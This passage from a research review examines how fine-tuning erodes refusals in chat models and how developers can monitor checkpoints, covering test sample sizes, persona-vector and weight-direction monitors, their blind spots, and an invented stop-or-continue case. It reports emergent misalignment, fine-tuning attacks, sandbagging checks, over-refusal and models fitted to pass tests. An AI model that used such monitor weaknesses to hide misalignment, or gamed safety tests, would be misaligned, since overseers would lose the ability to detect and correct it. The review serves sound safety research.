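| Qwen2.5 7B, median gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, median gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

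The examples that did the most damage also left the models closest to their pretrained versions, as elasticity would predict. But even after the most damaging run, Llama was still much closer to its chat version than to its pretrained one.

The new task could also have produced this pattern. The examples with the largest gradients were mostly questions with short answers, which a chat model would normally answer at length. Learning to answer briefly moves a model away from its chat style and perhaps towards the style of ordinary text, even if the model has no tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. The researchers also checked whether these examples push the weights towards their pretrained values. They found a weak effect in the final layer and none in the middle layers, and describe the evidence as preliminary.

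*Safety Offset Learning* has a cleaner comparison. The researchers added alarming words to harmless requests so that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused them, then trained it on the original harmless answers. The attack success rate on AdvBench rose to 69% when the words were scattered through the request, but was only 5% when the same words were grouped at the end. The model had initially refused both sets of requests at nearly the same rate. With the words at the end, it could apparently learn a narrow exception.

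Both runs used the same pretraining data, alignment data and number of new examples, so a pull that depends on the volume of data should have had the same effect in each. *Safety Offset Learning* used only one seed per run, but a difference of 64 points is hard to attribute to chance. What the new examples teach the model about refusing seems to matter far more than how much text it saw in pretraining.

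The end points of other runs are also evidence against a return to pretraining. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. The chat model's rate reached 87.9% after six steps on harmful examples, but was only 25.5% after more than 600 steps on SAMSum. If further training tended to restore pretraining behaviour, both runs should have moved towards 68.6%.

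### What each account predicts

For the comparison below, the forgetting column assumes that refusals follow the same pattern as the loss on earlier text, which nobody has established.

| | Forgetting laws | Elasticity | Measured safety behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the decline | Fast, then slower | Fast, then level near pretraining behaviour | Sometimes fast at first, sometimes delayed |
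| Recovery without safety data | None | None | Appears in several runs |
| Larger models | Lose less | Fall faster at first | Mixed |
| A few new refusals | No prediction | Should wear off easily | Restore most refusals |

Neither account explains why the rise was delayed in the LoRA runs of *When Safety Routing Breaks*, or why harmfulness fell in later epochs of the Canadian tests. Huang and colleagues' equation allows a slow start, and a recovery if the driving force changes sign, but no one has measured that force in a run that recovered.

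The two accounts agree about pretraining behaviour itself but differ most clearly about larger models. If a larger model retains pretraining behaviour more firmly, as Bethune and colleagues found, it should lose less of whatever resembles pretraining. Elasticity implies that it should lose more of whatever alignment added. As models grow, refusals could therefore become more fragile while general knowledge becomes more secure.

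Evidence on the effect of model size is limited. Ji and colleagues found that safety behaviour fell faster in larger models, but they used data that opposed the earlier training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models on benign data, and only the smallest became more harmful on average. That result favours ordinary forgetting over a return to pretraining behaviour, though the models also differed in family and safety training.

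A direct test would be to give several sizes of one model family the same safety training until they refuse equally often, then fine-tune them all on the same neutral data until their task performance has improved equally. Comparing each checkpoint's answers to harmful requests with its base model's would show whether the checkpoint was returning to pretraining behaviour or doing something new.

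## Monitoring checkpoints and deciding when to stop

None of these accounts predicts when a model will start to lose its refusals in a particular training run, so developers have to test checkpoints to find out. A good monitor detects erosion soon after it begins and rarely raises a false alarm. Developers also have to use the results to decide whether to stop training, which is easier if they have settled beforehand what result would make them stop.

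The developer can test what the model writes or look for warning signs inside it. Behavioural tests directly measure the behaviour the developer cares about and work on any model that accepts prompts. They are slow because the model has to write every answer and a judge has to grade it. Internal signals take less work to measure at each checkpoint, but they require access to the model's weights or its activations (the hidden states it computes while reading a prompt). The developer also needs evidence that these signals track behaviour.

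### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a checkpoint answers a share p of harmful requests. The chance that it refuses all of n independent requests is (1 − p)^n, so seeing at least one failure with 95% probability takes

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p).

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a test needs 59 harmful prompts if the model answers 5% of such requests, and 299 if it answers 1%. Twenty prompts without a failure are very weak evidence of safety, since a model that answers 5% of harmful requests would pass that test 36% of the time.

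One failure doesn't prove erosion either, because the starting model may also fail now and then. To distinguish a starting rate p₀ from a later rate p₁, using separate samples of n prompts, the developer needs about

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change (the test's *power*) at 80%. Telling 1% from 5% takes about 284 prompts per checkpoint.

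The formula assumes independent prompts, and extra answers to the same prompt are a poor substitute. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, therefore treats the prompt as the unit of analysis, not the individual answer. If ρ is the correlation between answers to one prompt, m answers to each of k prompts are worth about

km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent answers. Nadaf sampled 50 answers to each of the eight questions that Betley and colleagues made standard. If ρ were 0.5, those 400 answers would be worth about 16.

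Giving the original model and the checkpoint the same prompts makes the comparison more sensitive. If training has changed nothing, about as many prompts should switch from refused to answered as from answered to refused. A split of six to none, in either direction, would happen by chance only 3% of the time. In the best case, where the checkpoint still answers every request that the original answered, telling a 1% answer rate from a 5% one takes about 194 prompts instead of 284. The reduction is usually smaller because, as Larsen found, some verdicts change even when the weights haven't.

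### Repeated tests and false alarms

Testing many checkpoints creates another problem. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a combined chance of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

of producing at least one. Tests within a single run share a baseline and often the same prompts, so their errors partly coincide and the true figure is lower, but it is probably still well above 5%.

The developer could divide the 5% by 20, which would require much stronger evidence at each checkpoint. Keeping the same power would then take about 542 prompts per checkpoint, by the formula above.

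Confirming alarms on a second sample takes fewer prompts. After an alarm, the developer gives both models a fresh set of prompts and acts only if the second set also shows a rise. The chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.05², or 0.25%, which adds up to about 5% over twenty checkpoints. A real rise must now pass two tests, so the power drops from 80% to 64%, but using 380 prompts in each set brings it back to 81%. Since the second set is needed only after an alarm, a run with no erosion averages about 400 prompts per checkpoint.

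A missed rise gets another chance at the next checkpoint, provided that it lasts.

### Persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed using these vectors to monitor and control such traits in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method can extract a vector automatically from a written description of the trait.

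The model answers questions under instructions that bring out the trait and under instructions that suppress it. If h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ are the average activations in the two cases, the vector is

v = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖.

At step t, the monitor reads

m(t) = ⟨h̄(t) − h̄(0), v⟩,

where h̄(t) is the checkpoint's average activation on a fixed set of prompts. A rising value means that training is moving the model towards the trait.

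In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the vector for "evil" and compared it with other signals. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA and measured each one every ten steps. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scorable answers to 72 open questions were misaligned. For each model, they used four data sets to fit a formula that predicts this percentage from the signal, then tested the formula on three other data sets. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

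Their own monitor uses seven directions instead of one: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows how many alarms would be correct if only 5% of checkpoints were dangerous.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | Correct alarms if 5% are dangerous |
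|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 72% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 17% |
| Total change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% | 67% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 15% |
| Size of the LoRA weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% | 14% |

The persona vector misses few dangerous checkpoints, but a developer using it would investigate five healthy checkpoints for every dangerous one. Fitting the formula in other ways cuts its false alarms to 8.4% but misses about 15% or more of the dangerous checkpoints. Training loss, which developers already log, is close to useless for detecting them.

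### Does an internal signal give advance warning?

An internal signal would be especially useful if it changed before the model's behaviour did. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, the seven-trait monitor first raised an alarm before the model crossed the behavioural threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, with a median lead of zero steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor as a screening test, which takes little compute, to decide when to run the full behavioural test.

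A lead of a few steps could have gone unnoticed, because the checkpoints were ten steps apart and the behavioural measurement was noisy. With 72 scorable answers, four misaligned ones give a rate of 5.6% and five give 6.9%, so a single answer can decide whether a checkpoint counts as dangerous. A model with a true rate of 4% would score above the threshold about 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% would score below it about 31% of the time. The monitor's close agreement with such noisy labels suggests that most of the checkpoints were far from the threshold.

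Monitoring takes little compute because each check only involves processing 115 neutral prompts, without generating any text. Calibration is more demanding because it requires training runs that have already gone wrong, with behavioural scores for their checkpoints.

The monitor's failures also stem from calibration. Two of the three test sets contained bad professional or financial advice, which resembles the bad medical advice in the calibration data. When the researchers left the medical data out of calibration and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. Adding reckless sports advice to the calibration data largely solved this, so having enough dangerous examples seems to matter more for calibration than having the right kind.

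The monitor also failed when other conditions changed. When calibrated on LoRA runs, it missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning. When calibrated on the smaller models, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and it still missed 16% after recalibration on that model. The monitor also couldn't reliably detect danger in models that were already misaligned at the start. An alarm based only on distance along the main direction of drift wrongly flagged about 69% of the checkpoints during 626 steps of harmless Alpaca training.

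### Directions that mislead

A persona vector from one stage of training can carry information at others. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found this for four personas across pretraining checkpoints and post-training stages. The kind of misalignment a vector came from matters more. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) extracted persona directions from Qwen2.5 models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code or on medical, financial or sports advice. Directions from repeated runs on code had cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, but the similarity between directions from different kinds of data was only 0.03 to 0.27. Removing a medically misaligned model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, but removing the code direction didn't have this effect. A monitor that uses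 one fixed direction could therefore miss misalignment from another source.

Drake and Eberstadt also measured movement from the chat model back towards its base model. Every fine-tuned chat model in their main comparison moved strongly that way, with a cosine of about −0.75 to −0.80, whether it had trained on secure or insecure code and whether or not it became misaligned. An alarm on this direction would go off every time. (The result looks like support for a return to pretraining behaviour, but the training used a plain-text format without chat markers, which could produce the same movement.)

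The internal refusal direction is the obvious signal to monitor for refusals, and it moved in step with the attack success rate in Asif and Amiri's run. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) found cases where the two did not move together in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in succession and tried two ways of preserving safety with the same 500 extra examples. One method trained the model on supplied refusals and helpful answers. The other, *distillation*, trained it to match the original model's predictions on those examples.

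Training on the supplied answers rotated Mistral's refusal direction further from its original position but produced the lower attack success rate, so an alarm based on rotation would have favoured the less safe model. In Llama, refusals largely persisted even after the researchers removed the refusal direction they had extracted from the fine-tuned model, so refusal couldn't have depended on that direction alone.

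### Comparing weight changes with a misalignment direction

Another approach needs no prompts during training. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Fierro and Roger (2025) could detect emergent misalignment by comparing a run's weight updates with a misalignment direction. If V is that direction and the update covers all the training so far, the signal is

c(t) = ⟨θ_t − θ₀, V⟩ / (‖θ_t − θ₀‖ · ‖V‖).

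The developer needs the starting weights, the weights at each checkpoint, and V. V could come from a deliberately misaligned copy of the model, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues' danger directions do.

The cosine shows the direction the weights have moved, but not how far. Two moves in the same direction give the same value, even if one is ten times as long and does far more damage. Tracking the projection onto V as well would distinguish them.

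The evidence so far comes from models of about 7 billion parameters. Detecting misalignment during training may still come after behaviour has changed. *An Emergent Mirage* found another weight signal, the turn in an adapter's path, to be unreliable.

The training method could also make monitoring less reliable. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen on insecure code with LoRA, the weight change was concentrated on the persona direction at 3.7 times the level expected by chance. With full fine-tuning, the concentration was 1.4 times chance, and the model showed almost no broad misalignment. The concentration matched the behaviour in these runs. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the model misaligned about 22% of the time, even though the weight change was spread over many directions. A monitor that checked only for a concentrated change might miss this misalignment.

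Nadaf looked for a warning in the very first step. The measure of behaviour was a *margin*, the average log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones:

M(θ) = average log p(a⁺ | q; θ) − average log p(a⁻ | q; θ).

For each group of prompts, Nadaf calculated how much the first update should raise this margin. The result correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margin had moved at later checkpoints, up to step 375. However, it mostly predicts which prompts are easy to move. The gradient from ordinary chat pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more than the gradient from insecure code did (cosines of 0.023 and 0.019), so an alarm based on this signal would also go off during harmless training.

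For now, the decision to stop should rest on behavioural tests. A developer who has access to activations and suitable calibration runs can use an internal monitor to trigger extra tests between scheduled ones.

### When to test

The gap between tests should depend on how fast safety can decline. If the score can worsen by s points per step, and the developer will accept a rise of e points before noticing, the gap should be no more than e/s steps. With a tolerance of 5 points, the measured runs give very different answers:

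| Run | Steepest measured rise | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 100 harmful examples | 27 points per step | Less than one step |
| Qi and colleagues, SAMSum | 2 points per step | 2 steps |
| Asif and Amiri, ten harmful examples | 6 points per 100 steps | 83 steps |

Nobody knows beforehand whether erosion will start early or late in a run. A reasonable compromise is to test at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, then every 64 steps, which gives 16 tests in a 640-step run. The doubling intervals locate an early onset to within a factor of two, and the fixed interval afterwards keeps the tests frequent enough to detect a late one.

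Tests should continue after the task loss flattens, because misalignment can first appear around then. In the insecure-code runs, it became detectable only after the models had learned 93% of the task on average.

Saving a checkpoint takes far fewer resources than testing it, especially with LoRA, where the developer only has to store the adapter. It therefore makes sense to save more checkpoints than the developer plans to test. If the checkpoint at step 64 passes and the one at step 128 fails, the developer can test the ones saved in between to find where the decline began.

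The dense tests should start again whenever the data, the learning rate or the task changes. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained two models on code, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. Without protection, the training raised both models' average attack success rate, and much of the variation came after the last task. A model that passed its tests after two tasks could therefore still fail after the third. Safety behaviour that researchers have recently trained into a model can be just as fragile. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), it didn't survive further LoRA training on 400 conversations, even when all of them were benign.

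### What to test at each checkpoint

One safety score isn't enough to monitor training. In the insecure-code experiments, Schreiber and Goldstein found that only 5 of the 15 affected runs showed both broad misalignment and a loss of truthfulness. A developer who tracked only one of these problems would have missed some runs that had only the other.

Low attack success can also hide excessive refusal. On Mistral, training with supplied refusals and helpful answers lowered the attack success rate by an average of 51 points from the original model's, but raised refusals on a test of harmless but suspicious-looking requests by 53 points. Distillation lowered attack success by only 5 points and raised these refusals by 5. Task scores stayed similar, so someone who looked only at attack success and task performance would have chosen the model that refused far too much.

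Each checkpoint therefore needs tests of harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, stances on contested questions, open-ended misalignment and the task itself. It also needs a count of broken replies, because judges often mistake them for unsafe ones. Each safety measure should have its own limit, since under a single forgetting budget a gain on one test can hide a loss on another.

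### From test results to a decision

In this invented run, a company fine-tunes a chat model with LoRA to answer questions about its products and wants 88% accuracy. It will act if there is any confirmed rise in harmful answers, if the share of neutral stances drops below 70%, if refusals of harmless requests exceed 8%, or if broken replies exceed 2%. The table leaves out several uneventful checkpoints and the results of the open-ended misalignment test, which stayed at zero.

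| Step | Task accuracy | Harmful requests answered, first 300 prompts | Second 300 prompts | Neutral stances | Harmless requests refused | Broken replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 80% | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 67% | 1.3% | not used | 80% | 4% | 0% |
| 16 | 76% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 78% | 5% | 0% |
| 64 | 83% | 2.0% | not used | 76% | 4% | 1% |
| 128 | 86% | 2.3% | not used | 74% | 5% | 1% |
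| 192 | 89% | 7.0% | 6.3% | 73% | 3% | 1% |

At step 16, the model answers eight requests that it used to refuse and refuses one that it used to answer. A split that uneven would occur by chance 4% of the time, so it counts as an alarm. The second set shows almost no change, so training continues.

At step 192, 19 changes are for the worse and one is for the better, and the rise also appears in the second set. Broken replies are still rare, so the judge is probably right that the model has become more willing to help with harmful requests.

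The company could continue training and hope for a recovery like the ones in the Canadian tests, but nobody can yet predict which runs will recover. It could stop and use the checkpoint from step 128, which is two points short of the target. Or it could resume training from that checkpoint with a lower learning rate.

Some evidence supports using a lower learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 times the default rate. The alignment gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the insecure-code model kept 97.7% of its task performance. However, they tried only one reduced rate, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear benefit from changing the learning-rate schedule, so it is far from certain that lowering the rate will work.

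The company should go back to step 128 and resume training at a third of the learning rate, testing again after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. If the new branch reaches 88% without a confirmed rise in harmful answers, the company can use that branch. If harmful answers rise again first, it should stop and accept the 86% model.

Step 128 needs another test before release in either case. Seven failures in 300 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 5%, so the model may have changed even though no alarm was triggered. If the company tries to repair the model by steering its activations along a persona vector, it should test refusals again. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found signs that these vectors partly overlap with refusal behaviour. Steering made the models safer in most cases, but not in the case of sycophancy in Llama.

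### What developers report doing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on the final release candidate and several earlier training snapshots, some with safety training and some "helpful-only" versions without it. The stated aim was to see how capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk developed, not whether refusals had eroded. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes another part of the card, which describes checking 1,000 transcripts, some from two partially trained snapshots, for deliberate underperformance.

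Outside testers sometimes test early versions too. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* quotes Anthropic as saying it hired Apollo Research to assess an early snapshot for sabotage. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a section on how the model's internal representations changed during training, so at least one developer has looked at internal signals as well as behaviour.

These reports don't show outsiders how safety changed during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company takes snapshots at various points but reports results from the final ones unless it specifies otherwise. The finished Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, but that comparison doesn't show whether the behaviour was ever better during the same training run.

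The card also describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks that commits the company to test its models regularly against risk thresholds. As the card describes it, the policy does not require a new test of refusals after every round of fine-tuning.

Testing many snapshots creates a problem if the results influence which one the developer releases. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist objects to developers running the same tests throughout training, using the results to guide it, and releasing a checkpoint once it passes enough of them. The released model is then guaranteed to pass, so passing is weaker evidence that it is aligned.

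Chance alone produces a mild version of this problem. If 16 checkpoints all answer 5% of harmful requests, and a developer tests each on 300 different prompts, the one that looks safest will appear to answer about 2.8% on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts corrects that error, but not the more serious error that arises when training has fitted the model to a particular kind of test. The developer therefore also needs different tests that weren't used in training or selection.

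Less is documented about the checks that fine-tuning services run. Fraser and colleagues' OpenAI log shows that the company ran a safety evaluation on their finished model, but not what would have made the model fail. Checks on the training data have known gaps, since OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the identity-shifting examples in 2023.

Schreiber and Goldstein propose that providers give customers access to checkpoints and tools for monitoring alignment. Their claim that closed services such as OpenAI's don't offer checkpoints is too broad, because OpenAI's documentation describes checkpoints that customers can use. But a checkpoint at the end of each epoch would help little with a run like theirs, which lasted one epoch and went wrong within the first dozen steps in some models.
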